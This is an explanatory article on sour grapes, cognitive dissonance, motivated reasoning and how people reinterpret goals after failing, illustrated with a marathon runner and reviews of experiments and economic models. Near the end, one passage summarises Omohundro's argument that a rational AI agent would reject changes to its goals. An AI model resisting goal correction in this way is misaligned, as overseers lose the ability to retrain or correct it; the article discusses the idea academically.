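# Sour grapes, cognitive dissonance and the reinterpretation of goals to fit what can be achieved

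## Ways people close the gap between a goal and a result

"Sour grapes" means running down something that one wanted and could not get. The phrase comes from one of Aesop's fables, in which a hungry fox fails to reach a bunch of grapes on a high vine and walks off saying that they are sour. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have studied this habit and related ones, such as deciding that what one already has is just as good, or that one had meant all along to do what one did. The recurring question is what has changed when someone talks like the fox. The goal itself may have changed, or the person may want exactly what they wanted before and have changed only what they forecast, report or feel.

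### What the fox changed

In the Roman poet Phaedrus's verse retelling, in *The Fables of Phædrus*, the fox leaves saying, "They are not ripe yet; I don't like to eat them while sour." Taken literally, she has changed only her belief about whether the grapes are ripe. Her tastes are the same, and the word "yet" suggests that she might come back later.

A person can also close the gap by changing a desire instead of a belief. In his preface to Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), a study of irrationality named after the fable, the philosopher Richard Holton notes that the fox is mistaken to believe the grapes are sour, but would make no mistake if he simply stopped wanting them. S.-C. Kolm makes a similar point in an epigraph to the book's third chapter, *Sour grapes* (2016 edition). He remarks that the fox's line would be good Buddhism if the fox had seen through his desire, but that he reached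 it through an illusion about the grapes.

Retellings differ in which change they describe. An English version of 1867, Aesop's *The Fox and the Grapes*, ends with the moral "It is easy to despise what you cannot get", which sounds more like a change of desire, although the fox still says only that he is sure the grapes are sour. The moral of Gabriele Faerno's Latin poem, reprinted online as *Vulpes et Uva* (2023), is that when people's wishes turn out badly, they like to seem never to have had them. This moral is about appearances, which doesn't quite fit the poem, since Faerno's fox is talking to herself and has nobody to impress.

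The fox may have been right that the grapes were sour. La Fontaine says they looked ripe, but Phaedrus doesn't say whether they were, and in the 1867 version they are "just ripening".

Giving the fox a grape would show which of these readings is right. A fox whose belief alone had changed would find it sweet and want the rest. A fox that had lost the desire would agree that it was sweet but not want more. A fox that was keeping up appearances would wait until everyone had gone and then eat the bunch. Much of the research on people looks for practical ways to run the same test.

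### Six responses to one race

Suppose a runner sets out to finish a marathon in under 3 hours 30 minutes but finishes in 3:52. Before the race, her goal had a value, which was how much she thought reaching it was worth. It also had a standard, the rule for judging whether she had met it, which was her official time from start to finish. Her aspiration level, the result on that standard that would count as good enough, was 3:30. The economist Herbert Simon applied the idea of an aspiration level to decisions in general. According to Kunda's (1990) summary in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, people decide how good an option they need and stop searching once they find one that good.

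The runner now has a 22-minute gap to deal with. She can keep the goal, train harder and enter again. She can drop the goal, which psychologists call goal disengagement, meaning the withdrawal of effort and commitment from a goal. This need not involve any change of opinion, since plenty of people have given up on something they still think well worth doing. Or she can lower her aspiration level by half an hour to 4:00, which makes her unchanged time of 3:52 a success with eight minutes to spare.

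She might also decide that times are unimportant. If she does so because 3:30 is, or seems, out of reach, this is sour grapes in the strict sense, which means valuing something less because one can't, or thinks one can't, have it. Its counterpart, sweet lemons, means valuing something more because one has it or is bound to get it. She does this if she comes to prize the friendships she made in training because those are what she came away with. *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) applies both terms to how people judge coming political outcomes for which they are not responsible, so neither term requires that anyone has tried and failed.

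The last response is to reinterpret the goal, which means changing what it is taken to require while still claiming to pursue the same goal. Her watch pauses whenever she stands still, and it paused for 23 minutes at drink tables, in a toilet queue and during a bout of cramp, leaving a "moving time" of 3:29. If she now says that she broke 3:30, she has changed only the standard, by counting moving time. Her aspiration level is still 3:30, and she values the goal as much as before, or there would be little point in the claim.

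| Response | Term | Value | Aspiration level | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train harder | none (she changes the result) | same | same | same |
| Drop the goal | goal disengagement | may stay the same | no longer in use | no longer in use |
| Accept 4:00 | lower aspiration level | same | easier | same |
| "Times are unimportant" | sour grapes | lower for the time | same | same |
| "I made friends" | sweet lemons | higher for the friendships | same | same |
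| "3:29 moving time" | reinterpretation of the goal | same | same | different |

Given those 23 minutes of stops, "under 3:30 of moving time" is the same feat as "under 3:53 on the official clock". Reinterpreting the goal therefore has the same effect as lowering her aspiration level, but she doesn't have to admit to lowering it. This is not necessarily dishonest. The two times are the same when a runner never stops, so she may never have had to decide which one she meant. Most goals stated in ordinary words are somewhat ambiguous in this way. A fair test is whether she would have chosen moving time before the race, or would let a rival who finished in 3:35 with a long stop use it too.

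Her finishing time may be a proxy measure, a measurable quantity that stands in for what someone really wants. If she really wants to be fit, people can honestly disagree about which clock tracks fitness better. If she posts only the 3:29 and her running club congratulates her, she has apparent success, which means looking successful to whoever judges the work, whether or not the task was done. She can have apparent success without changing her mind about what she set out to do.

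An adaptive preference is one that someone forms or changes in response to which options are available. Sour grapes and sweet lemons can both produce adaptive preferences, and so can growing up where nobody runs marathons and never thinking of running one. Elster gave the term its standard use, and philosophers have argued since then about when such a preference is a fault.

### Dissonance and motivated reasoning

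Nearly every explanation of these responses draws on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. Leon Festinger's theory, published in 1957, is that this discomfort pushes people to change one of the thoughts. The runner's conflicting thoughts are "I am a 3:30 runner" and "I ran 3:52". *Avoid or verify?*, a study of health information on social media, lists three ways to relieve the discomfort: changing one of the thoughts, adding new ones (it was hot, the course was hilly), and changing how much one of them matters.

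*Vicarious Dissonance*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others), names the main methods researchers use to produce dissonance in the laboratory. In a free-choice experiment, people rate items, choose between two of them and rate them all again. In an induced-compliance experiment, researchers lead people to argue or act against their own view and then measure their attitude. Both designs show how people respond to a choice or an act they cannot take back. Neither requires anyone to fall short of a goal, so applying the results to the runner is an inference.

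Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by a wish for a particular conclusion. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) explain in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* that psychologists usually reserve the term for cases in which that wish outweighs the wish to be accurate. Kunda argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can construct a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. The runner can believe in her 3:29 because her watch recorded it, but she will not come to believe she ran 3:10, however much she would like to, because no watch recorded that time.

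### Effect sizes and replications

Suppose that experimenters pick half of a group of runners at random, tell them that they did badly in a trial run, and then ask everyone to rate from 0 to 10 how much finishing times matter. The runners with the bad news average 6 and the others average 7. Whether that is a big difference depends on how much runners differ from each other anyway. The effect size d takes this into account by dividing the difference between the two group averages by the spread of individual scores:

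d = (average of one group − average of the other) / pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation combines the spread within each group, giving more weight to the larger group. If it is 2 points here, d is (7 − 6) / 2 = 0.5.

We can also convert d into a probability, as *Not normal*, a simulation study of effect sizes, describes. Suppose scores are bell-shaped and we pick one runner at random from each group. With a d of 0.5, the runner who escaped the bad news gives the higher rating about 64 times in 100. With a d of 0.2 it is about 56 times, and with 0.8 about 71, where 50 would mean no difference. So even when d is fairly large, many individuals do not fit the pattern.

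Psychologists often call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, following benchmarks suggested by the statistician Jacob Cohen. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* warns that these values are arbitrary, citing a programme that reliably lowered suicide rates with a d of only 0.1. *Meaningful Associations Redux* adds that d, unlike the usual test of statistical significance, does not grow just because a study has more participants. A very large study can therefore establish a trivial effect with great confidence. Chance can also produce a large d when a study has few participants.

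One reason to repeat a study is that its result may have been luck. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) distinguishes reproducing a result, which means running the original data through the original code, from replicating it, which means collecting new data with similar methods. Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, define a replication as a study for which any outcome would count as evidence about the earlier claim, and they think it is wrong to focus on repeating the procedure. If a team repeats the runner experiment in another city, finds no effect, and then explains that runners there are different, it was not treating its study as a replication. On their account, a success shows that the finding holds under somewhat different conditions, and a failure suggests that it may hold more narrowly than people had thought.

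*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* reports a replication across many laboratories, undertaken because of doubts about how robust the classic studies were. A replication can show whether a rating changes but not why, because repeating an ambiguous measure doesn't make it less ambiguous.

### Four rival explanations

Even if the runners' ratings drop repeatedly, four things other than failure distorting their goals could explain it, and every study of the subject has to address them.

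The runner may have learned something true. Perhaps half a year of training for 3:30 took up every weekend and injured her Achilles tendon, and she now knows that a 3:30 finish was not worth it. Kunda recalls that in the 1970s critics explained each result in the literature on motivated reasoning by what people already believed and expected, without reference to their wishes. People often already believe what they want to be true, so both accounts predict the same answer, a problem now called observational equivalence. Hutmacher and colleagues describe an attempt by Celniker and Ditto to separate beliefs from wishes. Participants said whether they thought a policy worked and, separately, whether they supported it. They then judged the methods of a made-up study, some without knowing its results. Beliefs and wishes both biased the judgments. But people may believe a policy works because they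 support it, so this attempt does not fully separate the two. Assigning failure at random, as in the trial run above, helps more with the runner's case, because she may learn something about her speed from bad news that depends on a coin toss, but nothing about whether speed matters.

Or the runner may have revised her goal openly and for good reasons. She says she missed 3:30 and, with a new baby, will be glad of 4:00 next year. Holton allows that a Stoic or a Buddhist who sets out to want only what the world offers may be planning their character quite rationally, whereas the fox's desires, on Elster's account, shift by a mechanism that works "behind his back". The clearest sign of open revision is that the runner still says she missed her old goal. Researchers cannot detect this if they record only the new rating and never ask what the person was aiming at before.

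Another possible explanation, drawn from Faerno's moral, is that the runner is saving face. She minds as much as ever but doesn't want her club to know. This is less likely if people answer anonymously, or if researchers measure what they do when nobody is watching, such as whether she quietly signs up for another attempt at 3:30. Neither method rules it out completely, because people can also keep up appearances to themselves, as Faerno's fox seems to, and saving face is then hard to tell from sincere belief.

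The remaining possibility is that she has kept the goal and changed only her forecast of how reaching it would feel, or what she reports. Unlike someone saving face, she may sincerely predict that a 3:29 would not please her, and be wrong. Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent found this pattern in experiments that Pedersen (2020) summarizes in *Greener grass or sour grapes?*. People who got poor feedback on a practice test expected less happiness from a later top score, but when everyone received a top score, they were as happy as the rest. To detect this error, a researcher has to let people reach the goal and then measure how they feel, because a survey that asks the runner how much she would enjoy a 3:29 records only her forecast.

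## Theories of why aims shift toward what can be achieved

Psychologists have proposed several theories of why the runner who aimed for 3:30, and finished in 3:52, now counts her moving time. The theories predict mostly the same thing about what she will say after the race, but differ on what would make her more likely to say it and what would stop her. A test should focus on those differences.

### Discomfort or inference

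In Festinger's dissonance theory, the change comes from the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. According to the overview *Cognitive dissonance theory*, the greater the conflict, the greater the pressure to reduce it. The runner can't rerun the race, so she has to change one of her thoughts, and the easiest to change may be her idea of what "3:30" meant.

Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, takes Festinger to mean that beliefs, desires and actions fit together when the action is the one that best serves the desires, given the beliefs. On that reading, the runner's time of 3:52 doesn't conflict with her wish for 3:30, because she never decided to run 3:52. Something she did decide to do, such as skipping long training runs or setting off too fast, does conflict with that wish.

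Daryl Bem's self-perception theory explains the shift without appealing to discomfort. Bem thought that people have little direct access to their own attitudes and infer them from their behaviour, much as a bystander would. The runner remembers chatting at the drink tables and concludes that she can't have cared much about her time. Her underlying desire need not have changed, though she has sincerely revised her description of it. Of all these theories, Bem's is the closest to the view that only the report changes.

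Researchers can test the two theories against each other by giving people something else to blame for feeling bad. Suppose someone tells the runner that her energy gel makes people edgy. If discomfort drives the change of mind, she should now blame the gel for her discomfort and keep her goal. If Bem is right, being told this should make no difference. Kunda cites work by Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper showing that attitudes changed only when people were physically aroused and could not attribute the arousal to something else. She writes that most theorists took this as evidence that motivation plays at least some part.

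Greenwald (1975) describes another proposed test, in which researchers first remind people of their original attitude. Dissonance theorists predicted that this would increase the change, because the conflict becomes harder to ignore. Self-perception theorists predicted less change, because people infer their attitudes from their behaviour only when they have no clear inner sense of what they think. So if the runner writes down on the start line why 3:30 matters to her, the two theories lead to opposite predictions about what she says at the finish. But defenders of dissonance theory could also explain a smaller change, because an attitude is harder to disown when someone has just written it down.

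Cushman also objects to Bem that people in free-choice experiments not only rate the chosen item more highly but go on to choose it more often, which suggests that the preference itself has changed. This objection seems weaker than he suggests, because a runner who wrongly infers that she doesn't care about times might well stop entering races, and her behaviour would then look just as if her desire had changed.

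### Threats to the self

By 1990 hundreds of induced-compliance experiments had led researchers to narrow Festinger's theory. According to Kunda, they now believed that dissonance arises only when people freely choose to do something whose bad consequences they could have foreseen. Elliot Aronson had offered an explanation in 1968 with his self-consistency theory. He argued that dissonance is strongest when an action conflicts with a person's view of themselves, and most people see themselves as decent and sensible. On this account, the runner would not be much troubled by losing 22 minutes to a freak heatwave, but she would be troubled if she had ignored a forecast of it.

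Self-consistency theory also predicts that the effect depends on what the runner thinks of herself. If she has always considered herself a hopeless judge of pace, she would expect to set off too fast and would have little to explain away.

According to Claude Steele's self-affirmation theory, people are protecting their general sense of worth and don't much mind how they do it. If so, a boost from another part of life should work as well as a new way of timing marathons. Kunda reports that Steele and Thomas Liu found that people no longer changed their attitudes when they had another way to bolster their self-image. A runner who has just been promoted should therefore find it easier to admit that she missed her 3:30 target. Festinger's original theory does not easily explain this result, because the promotion leaves the conflict between her target and her time unchanged.

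Aronson's self-consistency theory and Steele's self-affirmation theory differ most clearly in their predictions about people who think well of themselves. Self-consistency implies that these people should change their minds more than others, because a foolish decision conflicts more with their high opinion of themselves. Self-affirmation implies the opposite, because they have plenty of other things to feel good about.

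Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones (2007), in *Cognitive dissonance theory after 50 years of development*, review research that challenges both revisions and supports Festinger's original claim that a large enough inconsistency is sufficient to cause dissonance, whether or not it involves the self. They also propose, in what they call the action-based model, that inconsistency bothers people because conflicting thoughts pull them toward different actions and make it hard to carry out any of them. If that is right, the runner should feel the most pressure to sort out her goal when she has to act on it, for instance when she has to name a target time for her next race.

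### Building a case

Kunda complains that dissonance researchers studied when people feel pressure to change their minds but said very little about how they do it. She proposes that what people want to believe affects which memories and rules of reasoning come to mind. People search for material that supports the conclusion they want, and they don't notice that they would have found different material if they had wanted a different conclusion.

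She supports this with experiments in which students came to think that either extraversion or introversion helps academic success. Those who heard that introversion helps saw themselves as less extraverted than the others did. But most of the students were extraverts to begin with, and they still described themselves as extraverts, only milder ones. In a related experiment, students who thought introversion desirable recalled more episodes of their own introverted behaviour, and were more likely to recall such an episode first. So the students' wishes affected what they remembered, but their available memories still limited how much their self-image changed.

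Kunda's account is distinctive in predicting that people can come to believe what they wish only if they can build a case for it. If two runners are equally disappointed, but one has a watch that records moving time and the other has a plain stopwatch, only the first should come to believe that she broke 3:30. Greater disappointment should not lead the second runner to believe it, because she has nothing to build a case from. This prediction is compatible with the theories of Festinger, Aronson and Steele, which mainly explain where the wish to believe comes from. Kunda's explanation is incompatible with Bem's theory, which does not involve a wish at all.

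Timing may matter as well. Kunda describes experiments by Philip Tetlock in which people who expected to justify their judgments to others were less prone to certain biases if they learned this before seeing the evidence, but not if they learned it afterwards. Tetlock was studying judgments about other people, so extending the result to goals is a guess, though a natural one. If it holds, a runner who knows before the start that she will have to explain her result to her club should judge it more strictly than one who finds out at the finish.

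### When invented reasons are useful

Apart from the action-based model, these theories mostly do not explain why people would have evolved to adjust their aims in this way. Cushman compares Festinger's theory to the claim that people eat because they are hungry, which is true but leaves out what food is for. A person who wants a cookie, believes the cookies are in the kitchen and walks into the living room by mistake is no better off if she decides that she never wanted one.

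He proposes that many actions come from instinct, habit or copying other people rather than from reasoning or error, and that they are often wise even though the person has no reason for them. By making up a reason afterwards and adopting it, the person turns that wisdom into a belief or desire that they can use elsewhere. In Fiji, for example, a taboo stops pregnant and nursing women from eating certain kinds of seafood, most of which are toxic. The women don't know precisely which are toxic or why, and most simply follow the custom. A mother who concludes from her own avoidance that the fish must be dangerous is wrong about why she avoided it. But she is right that it is dangerous, and can now work out that she shouldn't feed it to a sick relative either.

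This only works if people invent sensible reasons. Cushman suggests that they do something close to Bayesian inference, in which

P(reason | action) ∝ P(action | reason) × P(reason)

A reason for an action is more credible if it would have made the action likely and was already plausible. Someone who recoils from a snake could explain the recoil by supposing that snakes bite or that snakes shoot crossbows. Both would explain it equally well, but only the first was plausible beforehand.

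Under the formula, whether the proposal applies to the runner depends on why she slowed down. Suppose she did so, without thinking about it, to keep a struggling friend company. That is more likely if she values company, so it is some evidence that she does, and she might sensibly revise her goals to reflect it. A cramp would have slowed her down whatever she wanted, so it is no evidence about her desires, and Cushman's theory wouldn't justify her deciding afterwards that times never mattered.

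The main objection is that most rationalization looks like the cramp case. In a reply to Cushman, *Rationalization is irrational and self-serving, but useful* (2020), the philosopher Jake Quilty-Dunn argues that dissonance reduction is part of a "psychological immune system" that protects people from evidence that they are incompetent, immoral or unstable. In his view, it is useful because it keeps them motivated, but it does this by making their beliefs worse. Other critics point out that people who rationalize gender bias in hiring also tend to show more of it.

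Cushman largely conceded that this self-serving kind exists and is more typical, but he maintained that a "self-benefitting" kind exists too. He thinks that laboratory experiments are bad at detecting it. In one experiment by Tali Sharot and colleagues, participants believed that they had unconsciously chosen between two holiday destinations, when the experimenters had assigned them one at random. Their later ratings shifted by only 0.06 points on a 6-point scale. Cushman replies that people can learn nothing from a random choice, so a sensible person would hardly change their mind. That's fair, but the effect would also be tiny if rationalization were weak, as several of his critics think. A better test would compare choices that people make from long habit with choices that experimenters assign. His theory predicts that people would change their minds more after the habitual choices and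 make better decisions later. Cushman leaves the question of how often the self-benefitting kind occurs to future experiments.

### Choosing what to believe and what to want

Economists have tried to write some of these ideas as equations. They normally assume that people's tastes stay fixed. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, remarks that economists are much keener than sociologists on the principle of assuming a change of preferences only as a last resort.

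In *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982), George Akerlof and William Dickens hold people's tastes fixed and let them choose their beliefs. Their main example is a worker in a dangerous industry. Fear is unpleasant, so the worker gains by believing that the job is safe, and can often do so by being selective about information. Because the belief persists, the worker may turn down safety equipment when it becomes available, even though it is worth the price. The worker therefore adopts the comforting belief only if the relief from fear outweighs the expected harm from bad decisions later. The model fits Phaedrus's fox, who changes a belief while keeping her tastes.

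Eyster, Li and Ridout (2021), in *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization*, let the preferences move as well. Their example is Bob, who pays $100 for a ticket to a basketball game 60 miles away. On the day there is a snowstorm. He drives to the game anyway, although he would have stayed at home if the ticket had been free. In the model, Bob chooses both what to do now and a "rationale", meaning a set of tastes that he could plausibly claim as his own. He chooses them together to maximize

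(1 − γ) × u + γ × (v − v*)

Here u is how well things turn out by his real tastes, and v is how well they turn out by the tastes he adopts. The term v* is the best he could have done by those adopted tastes if he had known about the snow from the start. The difference v − v* is therefore never above zero, and its size measures his regret. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, is how much he cares about feeling justified.

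Suppose the game is really worth 180 to Bob, and driving through snow costs him 200. If he stays at home, he loses the 100 he paid for the ticket. He can't justify having bought it, because however much he valued the game, he would have been better off without the ticket, so his total is −100. If he goes, he gets 180 − 200 − 100 = −120 by his real tastes, which is worse. But he can now tell himself that the game is worth 300 or more to him, which would make buying the ticket and driving through the snow no mistake, so his regret is zero. His total is then (1 − γ) × (−120), which is better than −100 whenever γ is above 1/6.

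Two variations show why Bob goes to the game. If he gets the ticket free and loses $100 to a high utility bill, he stays at home because he has no earlier decision to defend. If he instead spends the $100 on a financial option that would lose him another $20 if exercised in a snowstorm, he lets it lapse, because he can't persuade himself that he prefers losing $120 to losing $100 in the way he can persuade himself that he loves basketball.

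As in Kunda's account, how people distort their choices depends on which justifications are available. Eyster and colleagues note that if Bob could adopt the tastes of a perfect stoic, who is indifferent between all outcomes, he would never regret anything and would never need to distort his choices. They recommend allowing only tastes that some real people would act on with full information. This rule allows a strong taste for watching a game, because some fans would knowingly pay $100 and drive through snow to see one, but it excludes a taste for eating the ticket, because virtually nobody would pay $100 to do that.

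Surprisingly, the model predicts sour grapes mainly when people could have had the grapes, unlike the fox in the fable. People who did too much in pursuit of something should come to value it more, as Bob does, and people who did too little should come to value it less. A runner who skipped training, and then realizes that 3:30 was within her reach, can justify herself by deciding that times are unimportant. But if the fox could never have reached the grapes, her only mistake was to waste effort on jumping, and thinking less of the grapes doesn't justify that. She would do better to decide that she enjoys jumping, which is closer to sweet lemons.

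Eyster and colleagues also use the same equation to describe an employee whose boss rewards past performance and can be persuaded to judge it by a different criterion. Here u is the boss's usual criterion, v is an alternative the boss would accept, and γ is how much influence the employee has. The employee makes exactly the same choices as Bob, so it can be impossible to tell from decisions alone whether someone is deceiving himself or managing his boss's opinion.

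### What a model of sour grapes has to explain

A theorist can easily make up a model that fits a single scene from the fable. In *Three Analyses of Sour Grapes*, Hill asks what a theorist has to account for and connects this question to the wider problem of how decisions made in different situations relate to each other. Logicians have developed general theories of how preferences change, but according to the paper's abstract, these don't provide a firm way to analyze this case.

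We learn little about the fox's tastes from her walking away unless we also see what she does when someone lowers the vine. A theorist who can give her new tastes in each situation can explain both her eating the grapes and her refusing them, so the theory predicts nothing. A useful model has to specify in advance how her preferences depend on what is available. If she is like Akerlof and Dickens's worker, she will still think the grapes are sour when the vine is lowered, and will change her mind once she tastes one. In Eyster and colleagues' model, she eats them immediately, because refusing would not make her earlier jumping seem any more sensible.

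Mongin takes from Elster a distinction between "thin" and "broad" theories of rationality. A thin theory requires only that a person's choices be consistent, while a broad theory also requires that their beliefs and desires be reasonable. A fox who wants grapes on Monday and despises them on Tuesday can meet the thin standard on each day separately, but it takes a broad theory to judge whether the change in his desires was reasonable.

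### A worked example

A simple example with invented numbers combines several of these ideas. Suppose the runner picks the standard that gives her the most satisfaction after subtracting a penalty for distortion, which includes both the strain of convincing herself and the risk that somebody objects. Judging herself by her finishing time gives her a satisfaction of 0.2 with no penalty, since it involves no distortion. Judging herself by moving time gives her 1.0, minus a penalty that depends on how she set the goal.

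| Standard | Satisfaction | Cost of distortion | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing time | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Moving time, if the goal was vague and private | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Moving time, if the goal was written and public | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.2 |

She switches to moving time if the goal was vague and private, because 0.5 is more than 0.2, but not if it was written and public. In general, she switches whenever the penalty for the distortion is less than 0.8, the difference in satisfaction between the two standards.

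Kunda's theory concerns the cost column of the table. If a runner's watch doesn't record moving time, switching to that measure is so hard that no amount of disappointment will make her do it. Steele's theory concerns the value of admitting failure, which is 0.2 in the table. If a promotion makes failure easier to bear and raises that value to 0.6, she still judges herself by her finishing time, even when her goal was vague and private. The table doesn't cover Bem's theory, because in his account the runner isn't trying to feel better.

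The example combines writing a goal down with making it public, and an experimenter would want to test the two separately. A target written in a locked diary makes it harder for the runner to fool herself, but nobody else sees it. If only publicity made a difference, that would suggest she was mainly concerned with saving face.

### Judging a new goal by the old one

The 1.0 in the table is what moving time is worth to someone who has already accepted it as the standard, and before the switch she hasn't. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), a paper about how advanced AI systems would behave, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro used the same point to argue that a rational agent will judge any proposed change to its goals by its current goals, and will therefore nearly always reject it. Suppose a system's goal is to collect and preserve books, and someone offers to alter it so that it enjoys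 burning them. The altered system would get great satisfaction from burning books, but the present system has to make the decision, and burning them would be disastrous by its present goal.

By the same reasoning, the runner should not switch. Under the old standard, moving time still scores 0.2, because she finished in 3:52 either way. The penalty for distortion lowers this to −0.3 if the goal was vague and private, and to −1.0 if it was written and public, whereas keeping her goal scores 0.2. Switching will probably also worsen her finishing times next season, because a runner who judges herself by moving time has less reason to keep going when she would like a rest.

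The argument assumes that the agent has a definite goal about the world rather than its own satisfaction, and that it knowingly decides whether to change that goal after correctly predicting the results. People often don't meet these conditions. If the runner never settled which clock she meant, she has no old standard to apply. If part of what she wanted was to feel successful, her present goals already give her a reason to switch. Omohundro made an exception for goals that refer to the agent's own goals. And if Kunda is right that people don't notice how their wishes influence their reasoning, the runner never consciously decides whether to change her goal, and she may already be using the new clock by the time she compares the two.

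Even an agent that decides knowingly can have a reason to change if its predictions are poor. *Coping with complexity*, a notebook about a 1984 paper by Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod, describes their model, in which an agent with wrong or incomplete beliefs gets better results by changing what it values. If the runner wrongly believes that more speed training is the way to reach 3:30, for example, coming to enjoy slow runs for their own sake could improve her official time.

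Even when people correctly foresee a change in their preferences, what they should do now can depend on why the change will happen. In *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, Spohn examines economists' attempts to find a rational rule for people who expect their preferences to change. He gives two example decision problems and interprets each in two ways. The formal description stays the same, but different strategies seem reasonable under the two interpretations. A runner who expects to stop caring about her times when she turns fifty faces this kind of problem. If she expects to stop because she will have learned that times don't matter, she has some reason to ease off now. If she expects to stop only because 3:30 will be out of reach by then, she has a reason to train harder while she still can.

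## Experiments in which people fail or lose an option

Researchers can test whether failure makes people belittle what they couldn't get, as Aesop's fox did, by making them fail at something, asking how much they would enjoy succeeding, and then letting them succeed. Sjåstad, Baumeister and Ent did this with a cognitive test in the experiments mentioned earlier. In other experiments, researchers have told people that a candidate will probably lose or that the government is about to ban something. Some of those people valued the thing more, the opposite of the fox's reaction.

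### Failing a practice test

Pedersen reports that Sjåstad and colleagues ran six experiments with 1,304 people in Norway and the United States. In five of them, participants took a practice round of a test and then got feedback unrelated to their answers. According to the team's own article in Scientific American, *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?*, half heard that they were in the bottom 20% and half that they were in the top 20%. They then rated from 0 to 10 how they would feel if the real test put them in the top 10%. The other experiment used feedback about academic performance.

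People who had received the bad news expected less happiness from a top score than the other participants did. In the last experiment they also expected less pride and less gratitude. The team assigned the feedback at random, so the feedback probably caused the difference. Two of the experiments were preregistered replications, meaning the team recorded its hypothesis and methods before collecting the data. This makes luck a less likely explanation, although a team that replicates its own work may repeat any quirk in its materials.

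Everyone then got a top score on the real test, and the two groups were equally happy. Those who had failed the practice round were much happier than they had predicted. If failing had removed their desire to do well, a top score should have meant little to them. Failing seems to have lowered their forecast of how happy success would make them without changing their desire to succeed.

One reason to be careful about this conclusion is that a top score gives people a motive to start caring again. From the bad feedback until the top score arrived, participants said that their performance on the test was irrelevant to their identity and future success. Scientific American takes their happiness at the top score as a sign that "deep inside" they had known all along that it was relevant. But they might really have stopped caring (sour grapes) and then started again (sweet lemons), because a top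 score is more enjoyable if the test matters. Offering people extra practice between the bad feedback and the real test would help distinguish these explanations, since someone who secretly still cared might accept it.

The other reason is that one group had improved enormously to reach the same score, while the other had done well throughout. *How Current Failures Affect Evaluations of Future Goals* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up study, mentions a survey in which 100 outsiders expected people who went from a poor result to an excellent one to be happier than people who did well throughout. If the outsiders were right, the people who had failed should have ended up happier than the others. They were only as happy, which could mean that some of the devaluation survived or that the outsiders were wrong.

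### Why bad feedback lowers the forecast

Sjåstad and colleagues think that people were protecting themselves, because failing a test hurts less if the test doesn't matter. They support this with a mediation analysis, which checks statistically whether a cause could affect an outcome through a third variable. They propose that bad feedback led people to deny that the test was relevant, which in turn led them to predict less happiness from a top score. The data fit this explanation, but the experimenters assigned only the feedback, so the last two steps could be reversed. People could just as well have decided that a top score would bring little pleasure and then called the test irrelevant to explain why.

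Another possible explanation is that participants distrusted the test. Someone who has always done well at school has some reason to doubt a short test that places them in the bottom 20%, and to see little value in a top score on it. This would explain both the low forecasts and the claims of irrelevance without self-protection. It fits the end of the experiment less well, because people who distrusted the test should have doubted their top score too, unless they found good news easier to believe.

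People high in achievement motivation were the main exception. They correctly predicted that a big improvement would make them happy. In an interview about an earlier stage of the research, when 700 people had taken part, Sjåstad told Folkestad (2017), in *Why do we give up so easily?*, that they still thought a top score would be great "even after a resounding failure". This doesn't quite fit the self-protection account, since people who care most about achievement would seem to have the most to protect. Perhaps they didn't see the goal as out of reach. A runner who has missed 3:30 four times but run faster each time may take bad news as a reason to train. The researchers measured motivation rather than assigning it, so something else about ambitious people could also explain the exception, such as more experience of recovering from bad marks.

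### When the test is only a game

Wang and colleagues looked for conditions in which failure would make a goal more attractive. In their first study, 350 people guessed the weights of things like whales and aeroplanes, and the numbers of things like leaves in a picture. The researchers called it a fun quiz and gave random feedback on each half. People told they had done well on one half and badly on the other expected more happiness from a future high score on the half they had failed.

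This result can be consistent with sour grapes, although it looks like the opposite, because the two studies made different comparisons. Sjåstad and colleagues compared people who failed with people who succeeded, while Wang and colleagues compared two tests taken by the same person. Someone who is already good at guessing weights has little to gain from another high score for it. Similarly, a runner with an excellent 10-kilometre time and a poor marathon time might say that a good marathon would please her more than another good 10-kilometre race, and still be less excited by the idea of a good marathon than she was before her poor one.

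Their second study comes closer to the original. They told some of the 407 participants that the guessing games were just for fun, and the rest that the games measured intelligence and could predict future success and happiness. Participants then heard that they were in the top 15%, in the middle or in the bottom 15%. When the games supposedly measured intelligence, worse feedback led to lower forecasts. The standardized coefficient was −0.236, which converts to a d of roughly 0.6 between the best and worst feedback if the three groups were about equal in size. With both versions combined, the same conversion gives a d of less than 0.3.

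When the games were just for fun, the researchers found no reliable effect on forecasts. They write that people with poor scores expected slightly more happiness than people with good ones, and count this as partial support for their idea that failure can motivate people. But the averages they give are 8.53 after poor feedback, 9.07 after middling feedback and 8.98 after good feedback, which is a small difference in the sour-grapes direction. Either their description or the figures must be wrong. Averages of about 9 out of 10 also left little room for forecasts to rise.

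Mood may also explain part of the effect in this study. Calling the games an intelligence test mainly changed how bad the poor feedback felt. People who felt worse reported lower self-esteem, and people with lower self-esteem gave lower forecasts. Gloomy people may expect less enjoyment from almost anything. An experimenter could check this by asking them how much they would enjoy something unrelated to the test, such as a free dinner. If the poor feedback lowered that forecast just as much, calling the effect sour grapes would be misleading.

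### Outcomes that people can't control

People also adjust their opinions of things that merely look likely or unlikely. Before the 1980 US presidential election, for example, voters who expected Ronald Reagan to win tended to prefer him. But a survey can't show whether the expectation shaped the preference or the other way round. Kay and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly varying what they led people to expect.

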